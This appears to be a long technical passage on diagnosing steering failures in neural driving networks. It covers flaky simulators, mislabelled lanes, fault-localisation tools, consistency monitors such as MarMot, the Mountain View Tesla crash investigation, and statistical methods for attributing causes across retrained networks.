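The labels, the image processing and the test all played a part in the PilotNet case, which makes it hard to assign to one family of cause. The labels weren't outliers, because humans really had driven those paths. More recordings with the same labels and warp would have contained the same misleading signal, so a coverage gap doesn't fit either. The best description is a design fault in the training setup, which the simulator then hid. Different swaps would have revealed different parts of it:

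| Change | Likely result in the simulator | Likely result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Train on lane centres instead of human paths | Network stops following the human | Driving improves |
| Train on real off-centre views instead of warped ones | Network stops following the human | Driving improves |
| Test the same network with undistorted images | Hidden failures appear | No change |
| Add recordings with the same labels and warp | Scores stay high | Little or no improvement |

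The group made only the change to lane centres, so the other rows are predictions. An engineer who changed only the labels would blame the labels, and one who changed only the training images would blame the warp. Both would be right, because the labels and the warp caused the fault together. Changing the test would have revealed the bad driving but not corrected it.

### Identical runs with different results

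Some simulators give different results when the same test is repeated with nothing changed, and engineers call such tests flaky. For *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of Bench2Drive's 220 scenarios ten times in CARLA with the same network. The number of violations differed between runs in 96 scenarios, or 43.6%. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, this happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. These figures overstate how often a pass becomes a fail, since a change from one collision to two also counts.

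In 217 of the CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator starts a scenario. Small differences in how other cars move can then grow into a collision or a near miss.

Steering tests seem less flaky. In the 96 flaky scenarios, the number of lane departures had an average standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, compared with 0.32 for collisions with vehicles. This may be partly because the network rarely left its lane. But Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a similar pattern. Between 1% and 74% of tests in their five setups switched between pass and fail, and the setup that tested only lane keeping had the lowest rate. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports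 a rate of 1–5% for lane-keeping tests, depending on how failure is defined.

Rare failures can still be severe. In one of Amini and colleagues' CARLA tests, a car with a conventional controller drove normally in one run but in another veered off the road, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building. An engineer who saw only the second run would have looked for a fault in the controller. Simulator bugs can also hide failures. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) describes one that let a car pass straight through a street barrier.

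Tests on real vehicles aren't perfectly repeatable either. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), varying computation times and communication delays could make a small robot pass a test on one run and fail it on another.

### Impossible roads and wrong lane labels

Many lane-keeping tests use roads that software generates from a few points, and some of these roads are invalid. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) accepts a road only if its ends are in different places, it fits inside a square of fixed size and doesn't cross itself. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) also checks roads before running them and doesn't count invalid ones as failures. These checks are especially important when software searches for roads that make the car fail. The generator in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) has to learn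 to produce roads that are both valid and difficult.

These checks cover only the road's shape, so a road can pass them and still have a bend too sharp for the car's speed. Running a reference controller on the road would reveal such a bend.

Wrong lane labels can make a simulator fail a car that is still in its lane. In PilotNet's simulator, a car fails when it touches a lane boundary. If a labeller places the left boundary 0.3 m too far into a 3.6 m lane, a car 1.8 m wide fails when it is 0.6 m left of centre instead of 0.9 m. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, human drivers spend about eight minutes in every 100 hours more than 0.6 m left of centre, but only about one second more than 0.9 m left, so nearly all the failures at that boundary would be false alarms.

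Consistent labelling mistakes can hide failures as well, because PilotNet's training and its simulator both rely on labelled boundaries.

### Pass criteria that penalise good driving

Even with correct labels, a scoring rule can give good driving a low score. PilotNet's comfort score is 100 when the car's sideways acceleration is constant, and falls as the acceleration changes faster. A car entering a bend therefore loses points even if it stays exactly in the lane centre. This makes it misleading to compare a score from a winding road with one from a motorway, but comparing networks on the same roads avoids the problem.

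Precision, another PilotNet measure, starts at 100% and falls by one percentage point for each centimetre of root-mean-square deviation from the lane centre. PilotNet typically scores 80% in simulation (20 cm) and human drivers 66% (34 cm). Skilled humans lose points for deliberately moving towards the inside of a bend, so the higher score doesn't make PilotNet the better driver.

Bojarski and colleagues decided not to define failure by distance from the human's path, partly because the human may not be in the middle of the lane. Under that definition, a network that used the distortions to follow the human would also have received a top score.

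### The gap between simulated and real failures

Most research on the differences between simulation and reality tries to reduce them, and relatively little measures their effects thoroughly. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how realistic the images are and whether the car behaves the same way in both.

One useful exception used a small car on indoor tracks. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a network with an early PilotNet design on real images, then tested it in four ways. On a track with obstacles on and just after a bend, the results were as follows:

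| Car | Camera images | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 5 of 5 |
| Real | Simulated | 5 of 5 |
| Real | Real, with virtual objects added | 0 of 5 |
| Real | Real | 0 of 5 |

The simulator's failures were all false alarms. Its car also turned left too tightly, with a radius 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. But using the real car made no difference until the images were real too, so the simulated images evidently caused the failures. Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as five failures against none.

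In an unfamiliar room, the network failed all three real runs but none of the three simulated ones, the opposite of the earlier error. Real images with virtual objects again reproduced the real result, though three runs each are weaker evidence.

The researchers also tested a conventional system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor. It failed four of eight real runs on the difficult track and none in simulation. When they gave it the obstacles' true positions, it passed all eight real runs, so the fault was in its sensing, a problem that did not appear in simulation.

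These figures come from a toy-sized car and a simulator with fairly crude graphics, so they can't be used to estimate how often simulated failures of full-sized cars are false. They do show that a simulator can both produce false failures and miss real ones for the same network.

### Checks before blaming the network

The easiest check is to repeat the failed run. If a car fails 30% of identical runs, a single retry after an irrelevant change has a 70% chance of passing, which would make the change look like a repair. Such a car would pass ten runs in a row only about 3% of the time, but ten passes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios, run ten times each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run.

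Repeating test runs also matters for automated debugging. Delta debugging, a common method, removes parts of a failing test and keeps only those needed to cause the failure. If a run passes by chance after an irrelevant part is removed, the method may keep that part. Shaw and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that check a program's intermediate results, because those results may differ when a driving test is repeated.

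A failure that persists may still be specific to the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritizes tests that have the same outcome in two simulators. This is a sensible filter, but both simulators may share a weakness, such as unrealistic shadows. The engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judge a simulator's realism by its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing control may be unsuitable for testing perception. If an engineer suspects the images, a run with the real car's camera is therefore much more informative than a second simulator, provided the engineer can repeat the scene safely.

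The lane labels on the failed stretch also need an independent check, from a second group of labellers or a measurement on the road. The image processing needs checking too. Bojarski and colleagues moved a camera between two known positions, warped one picture to match the other and subtracted them, expecting a difference close to zero. This works well for finding large errors in the warp, but it can't replace the lane-edge test, because networks can use differences too small for people to notice.

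## What diagnostic tools and crash records can establish

Once an engineer has repeated a failed run and ruled out a fault in the test, software tools can help look for the cause. The best way to judge such a tool is to try it on failures with known causes and count how often it identifies the correct cause.

Debugging tools for ordinary programs are of little use here. One common method, which Shaw and colleagues describe, ranks pieces of code by how often they run in failing tests compared with passing ones. A steering network usually runs the same code in every frame, whether it steers well or badly, so there is no difference to base a ranking on.

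### Fault-finding tools for neural networks

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared four specialised tools and the language model GPT-4 on 22 faulty networks. Thirteen were sound networks with one injected fault, such as a wrong learning rate or loss function. The other nine had real faults that programmers had posted on the website Stack Overflow, and repairing these took 2.7 kinds of change on average.

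*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the four tools work. DeepDiagnosis watches the training process for symptoms such as weights that don't change. UMLAUT combines similar monitoring with checks of the network's structure. Neuralint applies 23 rules to the program without training the network. DeepFD retrains the network and compares data from the training run with patterns learned from deliberately broken networks. GPT-4 was given the program, usually with the name of its dataset and task, and asked to list likely faults.

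The comparison used two scores. Recall is the share of the true faults that a tool names, and precision is the share of its named faults that are true. One real program, for example, needed five kinds of change. DeepFD named two, one of them correct, so its recall was 1/5 and its precision 1/2. The averages were as follows:

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Recall with alternative repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
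| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

Among the specialised tools, the best recall was only 0.31 and the best precision only 0.23, and these came from different tools. An engineer who relied on DeepFD would miss about two thirds of the faults.

GPT-4 did much better, and not just because it gave long lists. It typically gave six or seven answers, some of them only general advice. Four fault types picked at random from the study's 16 would include a single injected fault a quarter of the time, whereas GPT-4 found the injected fault every time. Its recall on the real faults was lower, at 0.62, and even that may overstate its ability, since it could have seen the Stack Overflow posts and their answers during training. But GPT-4 is several generations old, so current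 models may well do better.

### Many repairs for one fault

The numbers in the last column of the table are higher because a faulty network often has more than one good repair. In the earlier learning-rate example, a rate of 0.0001 left 90% of the error after 1,000 steps. Raising the rate to 0.005 would reduce that to under 1%, and so would training for 50,000 steps at the old rate. A tool that reports too little training is therefore as useful as one that reports a problem with the learning rate.

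Kim and colleagues searched for such alternatives by starting from a faulty network and changing one setting at a time. They trained each new version ten times and averaged its performance. They kept each version that did at least as well as the one it came from, then repeated the process with the five best for up to 48 hours. Any version that at least matched the known repair counted as an alternative.

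The search found an average of 69 alternatives per injected fault and 28 per real one. A few faults raised these averages considerably, including three with 170 to 291 alternatives each in a simple network that recognises handwritten digits. The median was 20 for injected faults and 13 for real ones, and four of the 22 faults had no alternatives.

The researchers then scored each tool against whichever repair best matched its answer. In the five-change program, DeepFD's recall rose from 0.2 to 1, because one of 44 alternatives needed only changes that DeepFD had named. This is fairer than accepting only one repair, but it's also generous, since a tool has more chances to be right when there are more alternatives.

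A successful repair also doesn't show that anyone has found the original fault. In a separate test, GPT-4 had to choose good settings for each program without any information about what was wrong. One network, which estimated the direction of a person's gaze from a picture of an eye, had been broken in eight different ways. GPT-4's settings brought its average error to 0.032 in all eight cases, compared with 0.046 before the researchers broke it. GPT-4 had apparently chosen sensible settings for the task each time, without diagnosing the fault.

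### Faults outside the comparison

None of these scores comes from a steering network. The benchmark originally included two faulty versions of one, the first with a wrong loss function and the second with a wrong optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). The researchers dropped it from the fault-finding comparison because DeepDiagnosis couldn't handle it, and from the repair tests because a single experiment took more than 48 hours.

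Steering is a regression task: the network outputs a number instead of choosing a category. The fault-finding comparison included only one such task, a real program with a wrong learning rate. None of the specialised tools found the fault, and GPT-4 named it in about one attempt in ten. One program is far too little evidence to conclude that regression caused these failures, but the result is a reason not to expect a recall of 0.91 on steering networks.

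The benchmark also excluded faults injected into the training data, such as missing samples or added noise, because the tools are meant to find faults in a network's design and settings. A tool that can only report design and settings faults may report one even if the real problem is a lack of left bends in the training data.

*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) describes a tool, FL4Deep, that covers more of the training process. On 100 faulty programs, it identified data-related issues with 84% accuracy. But the study covers faults in program code and explicitly excludes faults in the data, so these issues presumably concern code that handles the data. Inspecting a program and its dataset cannot reveal a coverage gap without information about the roads on which the car will drive.

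Injected faults may also differ from real ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared the two by checking whether the same test inputs expose them. Faults injected before training resembled real ones more closely than changes made to a trained network did. This supports Kim and colleagues' choice to inject faults before training. Real faults are hard to reproduce, though. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work that succeeded with only about 3% of the deep-learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow.

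### Monitors that check for consistent steering

A monitor runs in the car and raises an alarm when the network's behaviour looks unreliable. Unlike the detectors of novel inputs described earlier, MarMot, from Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, checks whether the network's steering responds sensibly when the image changes. Slightly darkening, blurring or adding noise to the image should leave the steering almost unchanged, and so should a change in contrast. Mirroring the image should reverse the steering. If y is the steering for the original image and y′ the steering for the mirrored one, the score is

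u = |−y − y′|

If the network steers 5° to the left on an image and 2° to the right on its mirror image, the score u is 3°. MarMot smooths this score over ten images and raises an alarm if the smoothed score exceeds a threshold.

The score measures consistency, not correctness. If a network steers half as much as it should on both left and right bends, its outputs for an image and its mirror image are equal and opposite, so u is zero even though the car runs wide. In the invented dataset with few left bends, the network steered half as much as it should only on sharp left bends. MarMot would raise an alarm there, but also on sharp right bends, where the network steers well, because the mirrored image shows a sharp left bend.

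Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on a small four-wheeled robot that followed tracks marked with coloured tape. Some failures came from outside anomalies, such as fog-like image effects, covered lines or a flashlight. Others came from faulty networks, which the researchers had trained with a wrong learning rate, noisy images or random steering labels. They also used recordings of an early PilotNet design in a simulator with rain, fog, snow and changing daylight. The mirror test gave these results:

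| Test | Outside anomalies flagged | Faulty-network cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, track 1 | 35–44% | 100% |
| Robot, track 2 | 56–65% | 100% |
| Simulator | 54% | 43% |

In the simulator, changing the contrast flagged 88% of failures caused by faulty networks, but only 17% of those caused by outside anomalies. The other check did better on outside anomalies, flagging 54%, so an engineer can't get both of the best results from one check. Both checks also gave false alarms in 20% of normal driving in the simulator.

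The monitor scored high on faulty networks on the robot partly because it had far longer to detect them than to detect anomalies. The faulty networks drove for an average of 20 or 40 seconds, depending on the track, before leaving it, while the anomalies typically forced the robot off within five to seven seconds. An alarm at any point counted as a success.

MarMot reacts to both outside anomalies and faulty networks, so an alarm is weak evidence of which one caused a failure. If half of all failures come from each, an alarm at the best rates from the robot (65% for anomalies and 100% for faulty networks) raises the probability of a faulty network from 50% to 61%. At the mirror test's rates from the simulator (54% and 43%), an alarm lowers it to 44%. The "faulty network" category also combines wrong settings with bad images and labels, so knowing that a failure belongs to it wouldn't show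 whether the design or the training data was at fault.

Another problem is that the researchers set the robot's alarm threshold 10% above the highest score from seven laps driven by a sound network. An engineer whose network has been faulty from the start has no such laps. If the engineer used the faulty network's own laps to set the threshold, its inconsistency would look normal.

### Heat maps of the image

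A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it affects the network's output. One way to make it is to change each pixel slightly and measure how much the steering changes. Another, called SHAP, divides the output among the parts of the input using the Shapley value described earlier.

A heat map can reveal that a network relies on the wrong thing, but different methods can give very different pictures. Suppose a network estimates the road's curvature from the lane markings and from a fence beside the road:

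output = 0.2 × curvature of markings + 0.8 × curvature of fence

In the training data, the fence always follows the road, so the network steers perfectly. When the car then reaches a bend with a curvature of 0.010 per metre beside a straight fence, the network outputs 0.002 and the car runs wide.

A heat map of sensitivity gives the fence four times the weight of the markings. That is a useful clue, although the map looks the same on roads where the car drives well. A heat map of contributions multiplies each sensitivity by the current value, so the markings contribute 0.002 and the fence contributes nothing because its curvature is zero. All the colour falls on the markings, and the network appears to be using the right part of the image.

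Even the more useful heat map doesn't explain why the network relies on the fence. The training recordings may contain no roads where the fence and the markings diverge, which is a coverage gap. Or the input image may be too coarse to show the markings clearly, which is a design fault. A heat map can't show details missing from the image or scenes missing from the training data. It is therefore most useful for suggesting a swap test, such as moving the fence in a simulator.

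Some monitors, such as ThirdEye, reduce heat maps to a single number and raise an alarm when that number looks unusual. Ayerdi and colleagues point out that ThirdEye has to run the network several times for each image, which may be too slow for a small onboard computer. The alarm also doesn't show why the network relies on the wrong part of the image.

### Rerunning a crash with one change

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, automate the swap test for crashes. Their tool rebuilds a crash in a simulator from the recorded positions of the vehicles, then works in three steps:

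1. It looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the crash, while leaving the driving system alone.
2. It compares the messages between the system's modules in the crash and in the crash-free run, to find the module that deviated first.
3. It restores the original surroundings and looks for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the crash.

The second step saves a lot of time because a driving system such as Baidu's Apollo has over 1,100 settings. The researchers applied the tool to 144 cases of 12 types.

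In one example, a driving system called LAV stops for no good reason in a roundabout in the CARLA simulator, where another car could hit it. Removing a red truck ahead prevents the stop. The truck looks slightly like a red traffic light, so the network that estimates whether the car needs to brake outputs a probability of about 0.2, and the system brakes whenever this exceeds 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 also prevents the stop, but raising the maximum speed from 35 to 50 km/h doesn't.

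This establishes that the truck and the threshold jointly caused the stop, because changing either one prevents it. The threshold wasn't necessarily badly chosen, since at 0.5 the car would also ignore a real red light to which the network gave a probability of 0.4. It may be better to train the network on more red trucks or give it a sharper image. ROCAS can't determine this because it changes only surroundings and settings and never retrains a network.

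That limitation matters even more for a learned steering controller, because most of its behaviour depends on the weights. The first step should still work well and could show that a shadow or a parked van triggered the failure. The third step might find nothing, or only a setting that hides the network's mistake without correcting it.

### Sorting failures and generating data

Ma and colleagues' *CorrectAD*, the system discussed earlier that generates training scenes, first diagnoses each failure automatically. To prepare for this, experts described the causes of a sample of failures, and a language model grouped their descriptions into categories. For each new failure, a model that processes images and text chooses a category, writes an explanation and specifies what kind of training scenes to generate. The researchers report that the whole system corrected 62.5% of failures on a public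 dataset and 49.8% on a private one.

These figures measure how well the repair worked, not whether the diagnosis was correct. The system responds to every diagnosis by adding training data, whatever the cause. If the failure remains, the system cannot test whether the network's design, wrong labels or unsuitable generated scenes are to blame. It also counts only collisions as failures, so it would not record a car drifting out of its lane without hitting anything.

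The researchers checked the explanations by measuring how close they were in meaning to the experts' descriptions. Agreement with an expert is weaker evidence than agreement with a known cause, as one of their examples shows. In this test, a collision means that the planned path comes too close to another object. The car never drives the path, so a slippery road can't cause a collision. Yet for one rainy scene, the expert's description and both automated explanations give a slippery road as the cause.

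### Diagnosis from recordings alone

Often nobody can rerun a failure, and only a recording remains. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can diagnose failures from this kind of evidence. The system receives a short fault report and several gigabytes of data from a driverless Volvo mining truck. It extracts a timeline, then several copies of Claude Sonnet 5 look for causes independently with different methods. The system ranks an explanation higher if more than one copy reaches it.

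The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents whose software fixes they already knew. Its top three explanations included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single copy working alone. With so few cases, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. The system cost about $8.69 per incident, while the single copy cost $0.94.

Naming the right file was easier than explaining the failure. Two engineers who knew the repairs judged whether any of the system's three explanations identified the defect. One accepted an explanation in 9 cases and the other in 4. In three cases, the system found the right file or module but neither engineer accepted its explanation. Because the engineers disagreed this much even when they knew the repair, a persuasive explanation of an unsolved failure deserves caution.

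A first guess about a fault can mislead an investigation, as it did with a truck that sometimes stopped at the edge of a ramp and sometimes drove onto it. The truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched off the search for impassable ground. The person who reported the fault had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. The single copy followed that theory and missed the defect. In the larger system, only one copy received the theory, and another copy that hadn't seen it found the real cause. Such theories are still worth investigating, because in another case only the copy that investigated the reporter's theory found the defect.

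All 12 incidents were caused by defects in ordinary software, where engineers can confirm a diagnosis by changing a line of code. If a steering network fails because its training data lack sharp left bends, there is no such line to change. A recording can show when the steering went wrong and what the camera captured, but engineers can't use it to test a theory about the training data.

### The Mountain View crash

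The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) is the official investigation of a crash that began with a steering error. On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was driving south on a highway in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. Ahead, an exit ramp split off to the left. A gore, a paved triangle that cars aren't supposed to enter, lay between the ramp and the main lanes. The car moved left into the gore and hit the barrier at its far end at about 71 mph (114 km/h), and the driver died.

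The car's data show fairly clearly how it steered. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, an article on the board's findings, the system lost the lane lines and began following lines that led left into the gore. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it detected a line on the right with high confidence. The car was then near the middle of the gore and tracking the painted lines on both sides, as if the gore were a lane. At 71 mph, a car covers about 110 m in 3.5 seconds. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic brakes activated, and the driver didn't brake or steer.

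Vehicle data showed that the driver had corrected the steering on earlier trips when Autopilot headed for the area where the car later crashed, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020). GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* reports that on one of these trips, on 27 February, Autopilot turned the steering wheel 6° towards the gore and the driver steered away two seconds later. In the last six seconds before the crash, the car detected no hands on the wheel.

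The repeated errors make a one-off cause, such as a brief sensor glitch, unlikely. They don't give a failure rate, which would also require the number of times the car passed the gore without trouble.

The board concluded that Autopilot steered into the gore "due to system limitations", and that the driver didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a phone game, and relied too much on the system. It also blamed Autopilot's ineffective monitoring of the driver. The barrier's crash cushion was already damaged, which made the injuries worse but didn't affect the steering.

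"System limitations" covers several of the causes that an engineer would want to separate:

| Possible cause of the steering error | Evidence from the crash | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The car couldn't follow its intended path | Unlikely, since it ran near the middle between the lines it was tracking | Commanded and measured steering |
| Worn markings | Plausible, since the system lost the lane lines and a later drive past the site showed a faded one | The same software on the same road with fresh paint |
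| Too few similar gores in the training data | None in the car's data | The training data, and a network trained with more gores |
| A flaw in the design of the lane detection or path planning | The system treated the gore as a lane, but that doesn't reveal why | Recorded images run through the original and a modified system |

Worn paint and a weakness in the software could easily have acted together, as the shadow and the training data did in TaxiNet. Later driving at the site can't settle the question, because after the crash the gore received painted chevrons and Tesla improved Autopilot's vision system. If later cars passed safely, either change could be the reason.

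The NTSB also called for rules on what driving-automation systems must record. For a learned steering controller, the most useful record would include the exact images the network received, its outputs and the software version. Engineers could then rerun the same network on those images, changing one thing at a time, though they would need a simulator to find out where the car would have gone.

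## Telling the causes apart, step by step

An engineer who has a recording of a failure, a simulator and the training data can test the possible causes one by one. Most of the tests take little work, and together they often rule out all but one or two causes, which the engineer can then check by retraining the network.

### The order of the tests

A sensible order is:

1. Repeat the failed drive, and check the simulator, the lane labels and the pass criterion.
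2. Run the reference controller on the same road at the same speed.
3. Vary the road and the light, one factor at a time.
4. Inspect the labels of the most similar training scenes, and count how many such scenes there are.
5. Train the existing network on the failing scenes, with correct steering, to see whether it can fit them.
6. Train new networks from scratch with one thing changed at a time.

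Simulated drives typically take minutes or hours. Inspecting labels takes people a few days, fitting the network to the failing scenes takes a short training run, and training new networks can take weeks.

The order depends on how each result affects the later checks, as well as on how much work each check takes. A faulty simulator would invalidate every later result that relies on it, so the simulator check comes first even if a fault seems unlikely. If the reference controller also leaves the lane because the bend is too tight for the car, there is no need to retrain the network.

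Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, give a rule for finding the fault in a broken device such as a printer. If exactly one part is faulty, and the cost of each check doesn't depend on earlier ones, the cheapest order on average starts with the highest ratio of

probability that this part is at fault / cost of checking it

Suppose wrong labels have a 10% chance of being the cause and take one day to check, while a coverage gap has a 40% chance and takes 14 days of retraining to check. Dividing each chance by its time gives 0.10 per day for the labels and 0.029 for the coverage gap, so the labels come first. Checking in this order takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6 days, compared with 14 + 0.6 × 1 = 14.6 days in the opposite order.

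Neither assumption quite holds for a steering network, because causes can combine and a reliable way to reproduce the failure makes every later test easier. But the rule justifies changing the order when the engineer strongly suspects one cause. If the car got worse just after a new batch of recordings arrived, the engineer should inspect that batch's labels straight away.

In the TaxiNet investigation, Fremont and colleagues followed nearly this order, testing the shadows and the controller before any retraining. At the start, they also dropped tyre marks on the runway as a possible cause, because these had almost no effect in early tests. For the retraining, they kept all the training settings the same so that only the choice of images differed.

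### What each cause predicts

The table lists the result to expect from each test if the steering error has only one kind of cause. A question mark means that the same cause can also produce a different result, or that another cause can easily produce the same one.

| Test | Design fault | Coverage gap | Training outliers | Outside factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the drive | Fails again (?) | Fails again (?) | Fails again (?) | Fails again in the same conditions (?) |
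| Reference controller with the car's steering limits | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails on a bend too tight for the car, succeeds with bad light or markings (?) |
| Vary the road and light | Failures depend on what the design handles badly (?) | Failures stop in conditions common in the training data (?) | Failures cluster in scenes like the bad samples (?) | Failures stop without the factor (?) |
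| Inspect similar training scenes | Many, with correct labels | Few or none | Several, with wrong labels | Many, with correct labels (?) |
| Fit the failing scenes | Error stays high (?) | Error falls, and similar new scenes improve | Error falls once the labels are right (?) | Error is already low, or falls without helping the car (?) |
| Retrain with a better design | Fewer failures | Little change (?) | Little change (?) | Little change (?) |
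| Retrain with more scenes of the failing kind | Little change (?) | Far fewer failures | Little change (?) | Little change (?) |
| Retrain with corrected labels | Little change | Little change | Fewer failures | Little change |

Repeating the drive helps only to detect a fault in the test and doesn't separate the four kinds of cause. Varying the light may not isolate a single cause either, because an outside factor and a gap in the training data can act together, as they probably did with TaxiNet's shadows.

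A network with a design fault can fit the failing scenes perfectly and still fail on the road, for example because it computes too slowly. Different causes can also produce similar retraining results, because a larger network can make better use of scarce data, and extra correct examples can outweigh a few wrong labels.

A novel input gives much the same results as a coverage gap.

### An invented case with a clear result

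Suppose a car travelling at 12 m/s leaves its lane on left bends with a radius of 40 m. On a flat road, these bends require a sideways acceleration of 12²/40 = 3.6 m/s². The car fails again when the engineer repeats the drives, and the lane labels are correct. The reference controller succeeds with the same steering limits, so the car can follow the bends at this speed. Changing the light makes no difference.

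The log shows that the network outputs only about half the curvature needed, an error of 0.0125 per metre. With 0.9 m of room, the car reaches the lane boundary after 12 m, or one second, and by then it points almost 9° away from the lane's direction. The frames for the fitting test should therefore come from the start of the bend. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which describes a method for training driving systems on their own failures, also uses the moments before a failure, because the failure may already be irreversible close to the final frame.

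The network fits these frames easily, which makes a lack of capacity less likely but doesn't exclude it. The engineer now trains five networks with different seeds for each of five versions, with equal numbers of training steps, and gives every network 100 drives. The failure rates within each version have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two versions is then

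√(5²/5 + 5²/5) ≈ 3.2 points

With so few networks, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors, or 7.3 points, to either side.

| Version | Mean failure rate | Reduction in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | – | – |
| Wider network | 58% | 2 | −5 to 9 |
| Cleaned labels | 56% | 4 | −3 to 11 |
| Two more hours of straight road | 59% | 1 | −6 to 8 |
| Two more hours of left bends | 8% | 52 | 45 to 59 |

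The extra left bends clearly prevent most of the failures. The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both versions received two more hours of data. The 51-point difference must therefore come from what the recordings show.

The width of the network and the labels may still matter, because the results are compatible with a reduction of up to 9 points from widening the network and up to 11 from cleaning the labels. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a study of droplet shapes, similarly notes that its own three seeds per model can rule out a large effect but not a small one. In the invented case, the engineer would need about 17 networks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point change.

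A small difference can also look real when it is due to chance. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two groups of five training runs that used exactly the same algorithm and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). The risk of such a false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. Correcting for the four comparisons in the table widens each interval to about 10 points on either side, and the effect of the left bends is still far outside that range.

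The test may also have been unfair to the wider network. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) points out that networks differing only in their seed are a small, biased sample of what a design can do, because other training settings also affect performance. If the engineer kept the learning rate that suited the original network, the wider one might do better with a different rate.

Some of the spread between seeds may not be a real difference between networks. If a network's true failure rate is 60%, results from 100 drives will have a standard deviation of 4.9 points by chance alone, which is almost all of the 5 points in this case. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found something similar in image recognition, where most of the difference between long-trained networks was noise from the limited test set. Driving networks can differ much more, as those in the NoCrash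 experiments did, so it's worth having each network drive 400 times. If the spread shrinks, more drives are an easy way to get more precise results.

Finally, the remaining 8% of failures may have another cause, and the repaired networks still need a test on unfamiliar left bends.

### An invented case without a single cause

Now suppose a different network also fails on 60% of its drives, and the engineer tests a wider network and more data both separately and together:

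| | Original data | More data |
|---|---|---|
| Original width | 60% | 50% |
| Wider network | 55% | 10% |

One of the two changes reduces failures by 5 points on its own and the other by 10, but together they reduce failures by 50 points. One possible reason is that the original network is too narrow to learn from the new data, while the wider network has too little to learn from without that data.

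Two changes interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The interaction here is 50 − 5 − 10 = 35 points, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 45 points, assuming five seeds per version and the same spread as before. The 5-point effect of the wider network alone is too small to distinguish from chance, so an engineer who tested one change at a time would probably discard the wider network, even though the two changes together give a 50-point improvement.

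The statistician George Box described a real example in *Do Interactions Matter?* (1989). The Swedish company SKF tested three changes to a ball bearing in all eight combinations. The cage design made little difference, but changing the heat treatment and the shape of the outer ring together made the bearing last five times as long. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades without discovering this because, according to Box, they habitually changed one thing at a time.

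Interactions also mean there is no single correct way to divide the blame. The split depends on which change the engineer makes first, even when the networks and failure rates are the same. If the engineer widens the network first, that change gets credit for 5 points and the data for the other 45. If the data come first, they get credit for 10 points and the wider network for 40.

Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe this problem in banking, where analysts explain changes in a loan-loss forecast by replacing the old inputs one at a time. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which averages each change's effect over all possible orders. Here it gives the wider network (5 + 40)/2 = 22.5 points and the data (10 + 45)/2 = 27.5.

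These shares add up to 50, but they are easy to misread, and the four failure rates are more useful. Someone who changes only the data will gain 10 points, not 27.5. The difference between the two shares equals the difference between the 55% and 50% results, which could be due to chance, so the shares don't show which change matters more.

The amount of computation also grows quickly, because k changes require 2ᵏ versions. And every combination has to make sense, as Mei and Lin note. For example, an engineer can't test a route input with recordings that contain no routes, so adding the input and adding the route data would have to count as one change.

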